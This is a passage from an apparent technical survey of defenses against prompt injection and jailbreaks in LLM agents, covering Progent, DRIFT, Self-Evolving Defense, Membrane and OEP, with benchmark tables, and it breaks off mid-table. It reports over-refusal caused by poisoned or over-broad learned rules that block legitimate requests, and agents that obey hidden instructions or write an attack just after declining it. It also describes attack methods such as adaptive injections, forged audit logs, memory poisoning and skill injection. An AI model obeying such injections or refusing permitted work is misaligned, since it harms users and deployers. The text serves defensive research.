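Progent can also miss some tool calls. In its proxy mode, which lets a user protect an existing agent without changing its code, Progent sits between the agent and its external tools, so calls to tools built into the agent bypass it. This violates Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every attempt. Developers can fix this by adding Progent to the agent's code, which takes a few lines.

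### DRIFT: a model judges the deviation

Progent refers a new permission to an approver. In the system that Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, describe, a model decides whether the change fits what the user wants. DRIFT has three parts:

- The *Secure Planner* is a model that reads only the user's request. It writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, with a checklist of values for each. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, a booking from London to New York fails the checklist even though it uses the right tool.
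- The *Dynamic Validator* compares each proposed call with the plan. If the call departs from it, the Validator considers whether the tool reads data, writes data or acts on the outside world, for example by sending an email. It lets reading go ahead. For the other two kinds, a model judges whether the call fits the user's original intent. If so, the system adds the call to the plan and checklist. Otherwise, it asks the user, which the tests treat as a refusal.
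- The *Injection Isolator* is a model that looks through each tool result for instructions that conflict with the user's request. A program masks them before the result enters the agent's memory.

For the to-do list, DRIFT's model would have to decide whether the user wants the agent to post to Slack. It can do this without interrupting anyone, an advantage over Progent with a human approver. But DRIFT has no equivalent of Progent's solver, and if the judge accepts a hostile call, that call becomes part of the plan.

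Reading can also be harmful. An agent could read the password-reset emails without any review, so DRIFT would have to stop any leak later. Opening a web page might count as reading too, even though the web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time to an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and ran it on AgentDojo.

| Configuration | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
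|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and Validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| All three parts | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator alone | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

This is the clearest measurement of how mid-task updates affect task completion and attack success. Holding the agent to its first plan reduced task completion by 20 percentage points. Letting the Validator accept deviations recovered 15 of those points but more than doubled attack success. Adding the Isolator then brought attack success below the fixed plan's level, so the final result depends heavily on a model's ability to spot injections in text the attacker wrote.

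On tasks of one or two steps, agents with a fixed policy did about as well as agents with one updated during the task. From three steps on, the success rate fell sharply with the fixed policy but stayed stable with the updated one.

With GPT-4o, DRIFT reduced attack success from 51.7% to 1.7%. Li and colleagues also ran an earlier version of Progent on GPT-4o-mini and measured attack success of 9.4% on AgentDojo and 15.8% on ASB, compared with DRIFT's 1.4% and 4.8%. Progent's rates were much higher than those its developers reported with GPT-4o. Using a weaker model to write the rules may explain much of the difference, though the comparison also comes from a competing team. Both systems used about three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

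### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo is a mild test for systems designed to handle changing plans. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which every task requires the agent to change its plan. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 pairings of a task with an injection. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has more tools to choose from.

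Every AgentDyn task also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that requires the customer to log in first. A defense can do well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction it finds in outside data, but doing so on AgentDyn makes the task impossible.

The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The figures for DeepSeek V4 Flash come from *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), which did not test Progent.

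| Agent's model | No defense | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3% | Not tested | 28.3% |

On AgentDyn, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 17 of 60 tasks with DRIFT and 44 without any defense. On the older AgentDojo benchmark, DRIFT lowered the same model's score only from 89.7% to 86.6%, so almost none of the loss showed up there. Le and colleagues were comparing DRIFT with their own defense, but the other three rows show a similar loss, and DRIFT's lead author also led the work on AgentDyn.

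On AgentDyn, DRIFT reduced attack success from 33.0% to 2.1% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced it from 37.8% to 1.7%, and DRIFT reduced it to 0.8%. But an agent that can't finish most of its user's tasks also has fewer opportunities to carry out an attacker's tasks.

Li, Wen and colleagues attribute DRIFT's losses to its dependence on the first plan. The Validator can accept a new step, but it starts from a plan written before the important facts were known. Progent struggled with the number of tools. The rule author made small mistakes in assigning permissions, and these accumulated over a long task until the policy blocked almost every useful tool.

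The solver would not correct this, because it blocks unapproved additions but leaves mistaken removals in place. An approver might help by restoring the missing permissions, if the rule author requested them. The researchers told the agents to finish their tasks without asking the user for confirmation, so the results don't show how much a cooperative user could help.

### Adaptive attacks on both systems

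Most of the attack figures so far come from standard injections. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the model that updates Progent's policy, again approving every expansion. The first injection contained text that took effect only if the model reading it was updating a policy, an idea borrowed from Choudhary and colleagues' attack on known-answer detection. The second was a request that the policy permit whatever the attack needed. The third came from AgentVigil, an automated search for effective injections. All three raised attack success only marginally.

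Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a much weaker model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as both agent and rule author. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo categories and ran everything three times. Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An injection that presented the harmful action as a necessary step the user had already authorized succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

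The lower figure may reflect a weak attack. Disguising the action to get it past the rule author probably also made the injection less forceful to the agent, which still had to obey it for the attack to succeed. In one of the three categories, no attack succeeded even without a defense, so the evidence comes from the other two. Under attack, the agent completed 45% of its tasks without Progent and 27% with it, and Progent increased the number of model calls per task about 15-fold. Narisetty and colleagues name two stronger tests they did not run: an injection optimized with access to the model's internals, and an attack that uses only tools the policy already allows.

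*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests both systems more broadly. The attacker can plant text where the agent will read it and count how often the attack works, but doesn't know which defense is in place. Over six rounds, a model proposes an injection, receives a count of its successes and writes a better one. The tests used AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks.

This more than doubled the standard attack's success rate against DRIFT, from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini, from 3.9% to 9.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.3% to 1.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to DRIFT's use of a model to judge instructions while the agent runs. DRIFT's developers had measured much smaller increases. They raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% by adding text that told the Isolator no instruction conflicted with the user's request, and to 2.0% with an automated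 search using PAIR. They targeted only the Isolator because they believed no other part was open to attack.

Five of the defenses that Ma and colleagues tested had held the standard attack to a low success rate on GPT-4o-mini. The new injections succeeded more often than the standard attack against all of these except Progent. They still succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, slightly more than the 6.4% against DRIFT, so Progent was harder to adapt an attack to but not safer overall. Both did far better than PIGuard, a classifier that tries to remove injections from tool results, where the success rate rose from 0% to 28%.

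A determined attacker could probably achieve higher success rates than these. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed their injections against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used one auxiliary model, then measured success against versions that used another. The rates could rise if the attacker developed injections against the same configuration they target.

Filters like PIGuard were particularly weak on requests that leave the choice of action to outside data, such as "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 54% of the time on these requests. With Progent and DRIFT, attack success stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request. When the user left the action open, they often derived a policy or plan that allowed only read-only tools, which blocked injected payments and messages. The same restriction stops the agent from carrying out legitimate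 items on the list. When there was no attack, task completion fell by 18 percentage points with DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini and by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, but by no more than 7 with Progent. On AgentDyn, where requests that leave the action open are more common, agents using Progent completed fewer than 7% of tasks with either of the two models that Ma and colleagues tried.

None of these experiments paired the solver with an approver that refused hostile expansions. With both in place, an attacker can't gain a permission by fooling the rule author, however good the injection is. The attacker can only misuse permissions already in the policy, persuade the approver, or make the agent useless.

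DRIFT also trusts the user's request, so it offers little protection against jailbreaks. When Le and colleagues ran X-Teaming, an adaptive jailbreak method, on DeepSeek V4 Flash, it succeeded about half the time with or without DRIFT.

### Forcing the policy to narrow

Progent applies narrowings without asking anyone, on the grounds that removing a permission is safe. This is mostly true for integrity, but it does not protect availability. A policy that allows nothing narrows every other policy, so the solver would accept it.

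In the running example, the hostile email could include a claim that the agent no longer needs Slack. If the rule author accepted the claim, P4 would lose the permission to send Slack messages, and the agent could not post the summary. Restoring the permission would count as an expansion. A user might approve it, but under the setting that refuses every expansion, the loss would be permanent for that task. This attack is an inference from the design, since neither Shi and colleagues' tests nor the later adaptive tests included it. It is plausible because the rule author removed too many permissions on AgentDyn even without text urging it to.

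A forced narrowing might also damage integrity. Suppose the policy lets the agent pay Joe any amount, and a planted page gives a price ten times too high. The rule author could narrow the policy to exactly that amount. The solver would accept the change because the old policy already allowed the inflated payment. The code would now allow only that payment, even if the agent later found the real price. This is also untested.

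A developer could require the user's approval before an update removes a tool entirely or fixes the amount of a payment. Users would then have to answer more requests, including many about harmless changes like the one from P2 to P3.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, in which a self-learning defense wrote an over-broad rule. Further poisoned episodes did not make the rule broader. That attack works only if the agent first follows an injection, because the defense learns from the harmful actions that result. Progent's rule author can read a hostile tool result whether or not the agent follows it, so even an agent that ignores injections might lose permissions this way.

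The damage should at least be shorter-lived in Progent, because it writes a new initial policy for each request. In the poisoning experiments, by contrast, the bad rule stayed in the defense's memory through later harmless use.

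## Rules learned from past attacks: Self-Evolving Defense

Progent and DRIFT start afresh with each request, so an attack that works once can work again. Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which Le and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps its rules between requests. When an agent does something harmful, a model writes a rule to prevent a repeat, and the system shows the agent that rule when a similar request arrives.

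### From a harmful episode to a rule

An *episode* is one complete task, with the user's request, the agent's actions and the results from its tools. SED handles each episode in six steps:

1. A program compares the user's request with the stored rules and picks up to three that resemble it in meaning. It also fetches the more general rule above each of them.
2. The program adds these rules to the agent's system prompt, under a heading that calls them mandatory.
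3. The agent works on the task. It cannot change the rules while it does so.
4. A judge, which is also a language model, reads the whole episode and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If it did not, SED learns nothing from the episode.
5. If it did, the judge writes a diagnosis, and a further model call turns the episode into as many as three rules. Each has a name, a scope, a list of warning signs and a list of responses.
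6. An organizer files each new rule in a tree. It can merge the rule with an existing one, place it in a family of related rules, put it above a narrower rule, or start a new branch. When a family grows, a model may rewrite the general rule at its head to cover the new member.

One rule from the tests applies when a user invents an unrestricted "developer mode" and then asks for harmful content. Under the rule, the agent should refuse that request but still do any harmless task in the role-play. SED retrieved this rule 303 times and counted 289 of them as successes.

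Le and colleagues call the judge "external", but in their experiments the agent and the judge were separate calls to the same base model, so the model was reviewing its own actions in a fresh context. The judge also reads every tool result, including any hostile email, which means an attacker's text reaches it in full, as it reached the judge in OpenAI's Guardrails. Unlike the Guardrails judge, SED's judge reads the email after the agent has already obeyed or ignored it, and the verdict can affect only later tasks.

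SED's rules are advice to the agent. They remove no permissions, and in most of the tests no code blocked a tool call. Le and colleagues describe cases where the agent had the right rule in its prompt and did the harmful thing anyway. In one, the agent said it could not supply an attack on a password database, then wrote one as an illustration of the syntax.

### What SED achieved

The main tests used DeepSeek V4 Flash. SED started each benchmark with an empty memory and learned as it went along.

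| Measure | No defense | SED |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attack success | 49.0% | 0.42% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 44.4% | 87.9% |
| AgentDyn: attack success | 33.0% | 0.54% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack | 49.1% | 69.3% |

SED did not reduce the number of tasks the model completed on AgentDyn, whereas DRIFT had cut that number by more than half for the same model. SED has no initial plan that can turn out to be wrong, and the agent keeps all of its tools. Because SED leaves the agent this unrestricted, it offers no guarantee comparable to the one from Progent's solver.

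These benchmarks probably suit SED better than real use would. SED chooses rules by comparing them with the user's request, which doesn't contain the prompt injection. AgentDyn repeats each request about nine times with different injections, so after the first successful attack on a request, SED is likely to retrieve a relevant rule for the next attack on it. Outside a benchmark, an injection it has seen before might arrive during a different task, and SED might then retrieve nothing useful. Le and colleagues list such retrieval failures among the reasons attacks still succeeded.

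They also ran two adaptive jailbreak methods on HarmBench. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies from its past successes, and X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to attack the target over multiple turns. Both revised their prompts in response to the defended agent's answers.

| Guarded model | AutoDAN-Turbo, without and with SED | X-Teaming, without and with SED |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.0% → 17.8% | 50.0% → 7.8% |
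| GLM 5.2 | 30.3% → 7.1% | 15.6% → 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.4% → 10.4% | 28.1% → 10.5% |

Llama Guard 3 hardly affected AutoDAN-Turbo on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the attack still succeeded 97.9% of the time. It succeeded 87.8% of the time against GuardAgent, which had the same base model check each action against a fixed specification. The base model's judgment therefore can't fully explain SED's result, and the memory must contribute a good deal. Showing the agent records of earlier successful attacks, without turning them into rules, cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate to 42.3%. Writing rules from the records cut it to 28.1%, and organizing the rules into a tree cut it to 17.8%.

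SED can learn from an attack only after it has happened. In one run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on ten, and the earliest successes came while the memory was still empty. The successful attacks took a median of 11.5 attempts, compared with 3 against the undefended model. A developer can reduce the number of early successes by supplying SED in advance with rules learned from recorded attacks. The rules also do not need constant revision. In a run of X-Teaming against GLM 5.2, the attack success rate was 23.4% without a defense, 13.4% when SED stopped learning after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when it continued. More than two-thirds of the improvement came from the frozen rules, which people would have had time to read.

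All the adaptive attacks were jailbreaks. Le and colleagues did not test SED against adaptive prompt injections, and none of their attackers tried to influence what SED learned.

SED also reduced the share of an agent's working code patches that exposed sensitive information from 19.2% to 2.9%, but some of that improvement may be noise in the grading. In the paper's example, the agent wrote similar logging statements with and without SED, yet the grader labeled one patch vulnerable and the other safe.

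### Who decides what SED learns

According to Le and colleagues, SED's judge is never given a benchmark's expected answer or its attack label. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, November 2026) reports that in the code that came with the SED paper, the AgentDojo evaluation used the benchmark's ground-truth checker instead of the judge to decide which episodes went into memory. The checker has a record of the instruction the benchmark planted and can test whether the agent carried it out, but nobody has such a checker for real emails.

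If the published AgentDojo figures came from this code, they describe a version of SED that never learned from the wrong episode. A real judge will miss some attacks, which will produce no rules, and flag some harmless episodes, which will produce unnecessary ones. Noor and Jiang restored the judge's control over what entered the memory for their own experiments, and SED still stopped every injection they measured. The attack success rate may well stay low in real use. It is less certain that task completion would stay unchanged, because using the ground truth prevents the mistakes that would reduce it.

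### One attack, one over-broad rule

Suppose the inbox assistant obeys a hostile email and forwards the password-reset messages. The right lesson is to ignore forwarding instructions inside emails. A model that sees only this one attack might conclude that forwarding mail is dangerous, and the assistant would then refuse its own user's requests to forward mail. Noor and Jiang tested whether an attacker could deliberately cause this kind of mistake.

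The experiment used AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The attacker hid an instruction in content that the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly called the episode harmful. SED then wrote rules from the episode, without the attacker ever touching SED's memory.

The agent was Nemotron Lightning 3.5, an open model with 30 billion parameters. A different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, served as judge and wrote the rules, so they were not strictly self-written. The experiment shows that a separate rule author could recognize the attack and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. It does not show how well Nemotron would have written its own rules.

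The researchers compared a clean memory, which contained what SED had learned from one unrelated injection, with a memory that also contained the poisoned episode. They built each memory ten times and froze it before testing. Each run included five legitimate requests to add or invite people, four unrelated Slack tasks, and the original injection hidden in six different tasks.

| Measure | Clean memory | Poisoned memory |
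|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs with at least one wrongful refusal | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

The original injection succeeded in all six tasks that carried it when the agent had no memory, but failed in all 60 attempts against the poisoned memory. The attack success rate therefore doesn't reveal the damage the bad rule does to people who want to add a colleague to a channel. Even a general test of usefulness might miss that damage, because SED retrieves the rule only for similar requests.

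The size of the effect varied. The agent completed 36% of the legitimate tasks in the first main batch, 52% in a second batch of ten runs, and 27% in an earlier pilot of three runs. The models' outputs varied between runs even at the setting meant to make them repeatable. With 50 tasks per batch, the gap between 36% and 52% could easily be chance. The more consistent finding is that every poisoned run in both main batches had at least one wrongful refusal.

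As harmless tasks accumulated, the agent improved somewhat and completed around 60% to 65% of the legitimate requests, but it still had trouble with requests to add several people at once. The researchers never saw SED delete the rule.

Once a rule has been retrieved at least five times, SED can refine it if its success rate falls below 40%. But if a success just means that no harm occurred, a rule that blocks everything has a perfect success rate, so SED will not refine it.

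The poisoned memory held only one other episode. A working installation would have more rules, perhaps 20 to 40 for each kind of agent, judging by Le and colleagues' tests. A larger library seems unlikely to crowd out the bad rule, though this is untested. SED ranks rules by relevance, and few rules would be more relevant to a request to add someone to a channel than one about adding people to channels.

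### Agents that ignore the injection

The poisoning starts only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction, so Noor and Jiang tested how often several models obeyed it. Nemotron did in seven of eight tries on Slack and in all eight on a banking version of the attack. Gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, did in seven of eight on Slack and six of eight on banking. SED also learned over-broad rules when gpt-oss-120b was the agent, but less consistently, because the author sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule.

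GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 ignored all eight injections of each kind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that wrote the rules, ignored all 16 of the banking injections it received as an agent. If it had guarded itself, as SED's designers intended, this attack would probably have failed.

That is reassuring about these injections, but less so about the models. An injection that works 20% of the time would still fail eight times in a row about 17% of the time, and the attacker needs only one success. Le and colleagues also found that hidden instructions succeeded against the undefended Kimi K3 between 26% and 41% of the time on DTap, a benchmark with customer-records, workflow and coding agents. A better injection could presumably poison SED on that model too, though nobody has tried.

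An attacker might also skip the injection and try to convince the judge that a harmful action had taken place. Noor and Jiang tested this by planting forged evidence of such an action in tool results, as fake audit logs, system notices and receipts. The forgeries failed in all ten cases, and the judge did recognize real harmful actions. It seems to have based its decisions on the agent's actions and ignored the claims in the data. Ten cases is a small sample, though, and the paper describes no attempt to optimize the forged text against the judge, a method that worked well against the judges in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

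### Attempts to weaken the defense

The forged evidence was one of five attacks on the integrity of SED's learning. The other four also failed:

- The attacker tried to get the injected instruction copied into a rule, so that the agent would read it as part of its system prompt. The rule author described the attack in general terms and left the instruction itself out.
- The attacker filled the memory with other entries to push a useful rule out of sight. SED still ranked the useful rule highly, because it selects by relevance and not by age.
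- The attacker added related rules in the hope that the organizer would merge them into something unsafe. The organizer kept the protection or made it stronger.
- The attacker divided a harmful action into steps that each looked innocent. The judge recognized the combined harm in all three cases.

The results suggest why an attacker can more easily make a learned defense too strict than too permissive. SED writes rules only from episodes that the judge has called harmful, and its author is instructed to write a rule that would have prevented the episode. An attacker who wants a permissive rule has to overcome both constraints, while one who wants an excessive rule only has to supply a real attack and let the author overreact. MetaSC lacks this bias toward strictness because its author rewrites the principle after every answer, harmful or not.

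However, some of these properties also help an attacker who wants to cause over-refusal. Ranking by relevance keeps a bad rule in view just as it kept the useful one. An organizer that strengthens protection may also broaden a rule that is already too broad. Noor and Jiang did not measure how much the organizer contributed to the refusals.

### Bad rules without an attacker

SED can also learn bad rules from its own mistakes. Noor and Jiang found that the judge sometimes flagged legitimate actions that merely looked sensitive, such as adding an internal colleague, summarizing a restricted channel for someone with access to it, or updating a record. Each mistake can produce a rule that can block the next person who asks for the same thing. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

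Le and colleagues had already seen a mild case. They tested 14 rules that SED had learned from AgentHarm's harmful tasks on its harmless ones. The agent's average score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and its refusal rate rose from zero to 5.1%. When SED went on learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. Some of those tasks reached a legitimate goal by steps that would look bad in isolation, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge classified them as harmful, and the new rules blocked similar tasks.

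The losses are small. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, the learned rules reduced the share that the model answered from 97.6% to 96.0%. But both tests were short, and SED doesn't learn from wrongful refusals, because the judge rates refusals as harmless. Wrongful refusals can therefore accumulate, and the system has no signal for correcting them.

### Two ways to narrow a rule

Noor and Jiang tried two repairs, both of which act before a rule enters memory.

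The first gives the rule author a harmless episode alongside the harmful one. If the attack used instructions on a web page to make the agent add an outsider to a channel, the harmless episode might show the agent adding someone because the user asked. Comparing the two can show the rule author that the difference is who made the request. Someone has to choose the harmless episode by hand.

The second repair, which they call a broadness-check gate, generates its own examples:

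1. A model reads the proposed rule and the attack, and writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action. They include adding one person, adding several, and inviting people from inside and outside the organization.
2. A program checks whether the rule covers such actions without mentioning who asked for them. A model also checks whether the rule would reject any of the eight requests. Either sign is enough to call the rule too broad.
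3. The author rewrites a broad rule to allow requests that come from the user, and the gate tests it again. It gets two tries.
4. The gate accepts the new version if it is no longer too broad and still detects the original attack. If neither try succeeds, the gate keeps the narrowest version that detects the attack.

In the ten runs used to evaluate the gate, the author proposed 25 rules. Fifteen already applied only to requests from untrusted sources. The gate narrowed nine of the other ten, and the last one stayed too broad.

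| Memory | Nemotron: legitimate tasks completed | Nemotron: runs with a wrongful refusal | gpt-oss-120b: legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 10 of 10 | 44% |
| Matched harmless example | 82% | 7 of 10 | 72% |
| Broadness-check gate | 88% | 5 of 10 | 60% |

The original injection failed in all 60 attempts in every condition, so neither repair weakened the protection the researchers measured. Neither repair is clearly better, because the difference on Nemotron could be due to chance and the order reverses on gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss-120b figures need some caution. Noor and Jiang say they cover only the two tasks the model could do reliably with a clean memory, but ten runs of two tasks can't produce 44% or 72%, so the number of trials must differ from their description.

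The gate did much better than the matched example on one task, adding several people at once. Nemotron succeeded in eight of ten runs with the gate and three of ten with the example. A single example shows the rule's author only one safe request, so the author may still misjudge others. The gate's eight requests cover a wider range, but the experiment favors the gate because its categories are all kinds of membership request, which is what the experiment tested. The gate's program for spotting broad rules also looks for actions such as adding, inviting and granting access, so a developer who wanted to protect payments or file deletion would have to extend it.

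Some refusals remained even when the rule was right. The rule expressly allowed requests from the user, but the agent refused them because they looked like the attack. This is the opposite of the problem in earlier sections, where models often failed to apply rules they were supposed to enforce. Better wording cannot fully prevent such refusals. A better test would run the agent with the new rule on legitimate tasks before accepting the rule, which Noor and Jiang suggest but did not try.

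### Learning both sides of the line

The idea of a matched harmless example comes from Membrane, the jailbreak defense whose memory Choi and colleagues tried to poison. One of its paired entries covers persuasive requests for weapons. It blocks requests for operational detail that are framed as fiction or research, but allows brainstorming about safety procedures that uses the same vocabulary.

Membrane learns from two kinds of mistake, letting a harmful request through and refusing its harmless counterpart, which gives it the signal that SED lacks. After each mistake, a model can create, update or delete an entry. Membrane files entries by the method of attack instead of the topic, as Hu and Hooi's rule list does. When the researchers tested entries learned from one jailbreak method on other methods, the entries kept about 87% of their effectiveness, on a combined measure of attacks blocked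 and harmless requests allowed.

The pairing matters most for agents. On AgentHarm, Membrane refused between 7% and 14% of harmless tasks, depending on the jailbreak used, while four other guards refused between 28% and 85%. When the researchers removed the paired conditions from the entries, attack success on AgentHarm fell from 25.9% to 19.4%, but false refusals rose from 6.3% to 20.5%.

Membrane's moderation also has a drawback. It let through 53% of harmful agent tasks disguised by PAP, a method that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. Learning during use reduced the number of missed attacks but brought back some of the over-refusal. In a live test on PAP, which was new to Membrane's memory, attack success fell from 74% to 35% while false refusals rose from 5% to 17%.

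All of these tests used harmless counterparts prepared in advance. AgentHarm supplies its own, and Choi and colleagues had a model write them for HarmBench. In real use, the system would have to produce a good counterpart for each new attack as it arrived, which the researchers leave to future work. The broadness-check gate is one attempt at the same problem.

Membrane resisted poisoning better than SED, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. In Choi and colleagues' test of Membrane, a black-box attacker who had to go through the normal learning process caused only a small rise in false refusals, even at a poisoning rate of 20%. Noor and Jiang needed one episode to poison SED. But Membrane started with a memory built from many clean pairs, while the poisoned SED memory held almost nothing besides the poison.

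The *white-box* attacker, who could write entries straight into the store, did more damage. A poisoning rate of 10%, which was harmless in the black-box test, raised false refusals from 10.8% to 22.1%. Attempts to get harmful requests accepted failed. In the black-box test at a 20% poisoning rate, the false lessons used for this made the guard stricter instead, raising false refusals from 5.0% to 9.2%.

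Membrane's judge may overrule the entries it retrieves, whereas SED presents its rules to the agent as mandatory. This makes it harder for a jailbreaker to talk the agent out of a rule, but also harder for the agent to disregard a wrong one.

### Bad lessons in agents that solve tasks

Over-general rules are a problem for any agent that writes its own lessons, even when the lessons don't concern security. *OEP* describes an attack on agents that review their past cases to improve at solving mathematics problems, answering medical questions and using tools. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits a series of cases. Each contains an unusual problem, a method that works for it, and a warning that handling it differently will lead to disaster.

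In one example, the cases describe trips ruined by a hurricane and a blizzard because nobody had checked the forecast. The agent concludes that it must check the weather before making any travel arrangement. When a user later asks for a flight to an indoor business meeting, the agent checks the weather first, which wastes a little time and money. In medicine, the agent learned to favor the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences, and got a question wrong by choosing dengue fever over the milder disease that fitted the symptoms.

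Most of the attack's success comes from the warnings. With GPT-4o on mathematics problems, the attack succeeded 15% of the time when the cases contained only a problem and a solution, and 59% when they also contained a disaster. SED's rule author always works from a disaster, because SED learns only from episodes that the judge has labeled harmful. This may partly explain why it overreacts, though Noor and Jiang did not test this.

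The attack worked best when the attacker supplied every case the agent reviewed. It worked poorly when the attacker supplied only a small share, since the agent could compare those cases with ordinary ones. SED can write a rule from a single harmful episode, so the model writing the rule may see only the attacker's case, which is the condition where the attack worked best.

Poisoning SED fails if the agent is good at resisting injections, so better models should make it harder. OEP doesn't need the agent to obey a hidden instruction, and it succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on the smaller GPT-4o-mini (59% against 31% on mathematics). With the newer GPT-5.4 in the OpenClaw agent, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 99% to 29%. The OEP paper suggests that more capable models follow the lessons they have written more faithfully.

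Filtering the input does not solve the problem either. When a model screened cases and memories for harmful or false content, the success rates of four earlier memory attacks fell below 15%. OEP's fell only from 59% to 40%, because each of its cases was plausible and had a correct solution. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that four detectors built for prompt injections also could not reliably recognize poisoned memories that looked like legitimate content. The hostile instruction in Noor and Jiang's attack would be easier to spot, but by the time SED writes its rule, the record of the attack is accurate and the judge is right to keep it.

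Checking the lesson against more evidence before the agent adopted it helped against OEP. Attack success on mathematics fell from 59% to 37% when the agent first searched for other cases, and to 29% when several agents questioned the lesson in a debate.

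## Which checks are independent of the rule author

A second check adds protection only where it catches the rule author's mistakes. Agents that debate a lesson before adopting it can still all make the same mistake. A check can run on a different model from the rule author, read different information, use a different method such as code or a proof, or answer to a different authority, usually a person. It can differ in one of these ways but not the others. A Gemini judge that reads the same hostile email as a Claude agent differs only in its model. Conseca's policy author may be the same model as the planner, but it never reads the email.

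### Different models, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one test, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected from guessing. In a larger test of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected from guessing.

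In these two tests, models from the same developer matched 2 to 7 percentage points more often. But more accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different developers. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a formula they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

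CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer, averaged over all questions, and c_exp is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two judges each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. With independent errors, they would agree on 82% of the questions. If they agree on 91% instead, CAPA is 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would.

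"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. It found that CAPA, a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, rose with ability. The researchers also had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A judge from another company may therefore still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the rules.

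Both papers used exam questions, not safety rules. Kim and colleagues' measure also can't be used for judges that only answer yes or no, because two wrong judges then always give the same answer. The relevant measure for those judges is how often both are wrong about the same case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this for judges that pick the better of two answers. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.42 for leading models from different developers and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. Leading models shared fewer errors with open-weight judges than with each other, so a less capable judge might add more than another top model.

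These correlations limit what a large panel can add. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independence predicted almost none. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models still provided only about two effective votes.

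Some of this overlap may come from cases that are hard for every model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of jailbreak defenses, found that the association between failures in one group of safeguards fell by 71% after accounting for how readily the undefended model complied with each request. Another model is unlikely to help much with such cases, but a check that has different evidence might.

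### The same model with different information

Coding agents can load *skills*, files of instructions for particular kinds of task. Users often download skills from public marketplaces, and an attacker can hide a malicious instruction in one. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent instructed to protect itself with an agent whose skill files first go through a *guardian*, a separate model call that removes suspicious instructions. The guardian doesn't know the user's task or the agent's plan.

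Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both the agent and the guardian. The table covers 139 combinations of a task and an injection, and task completion was measured on 100 of them.

| Protection | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 80.0% |
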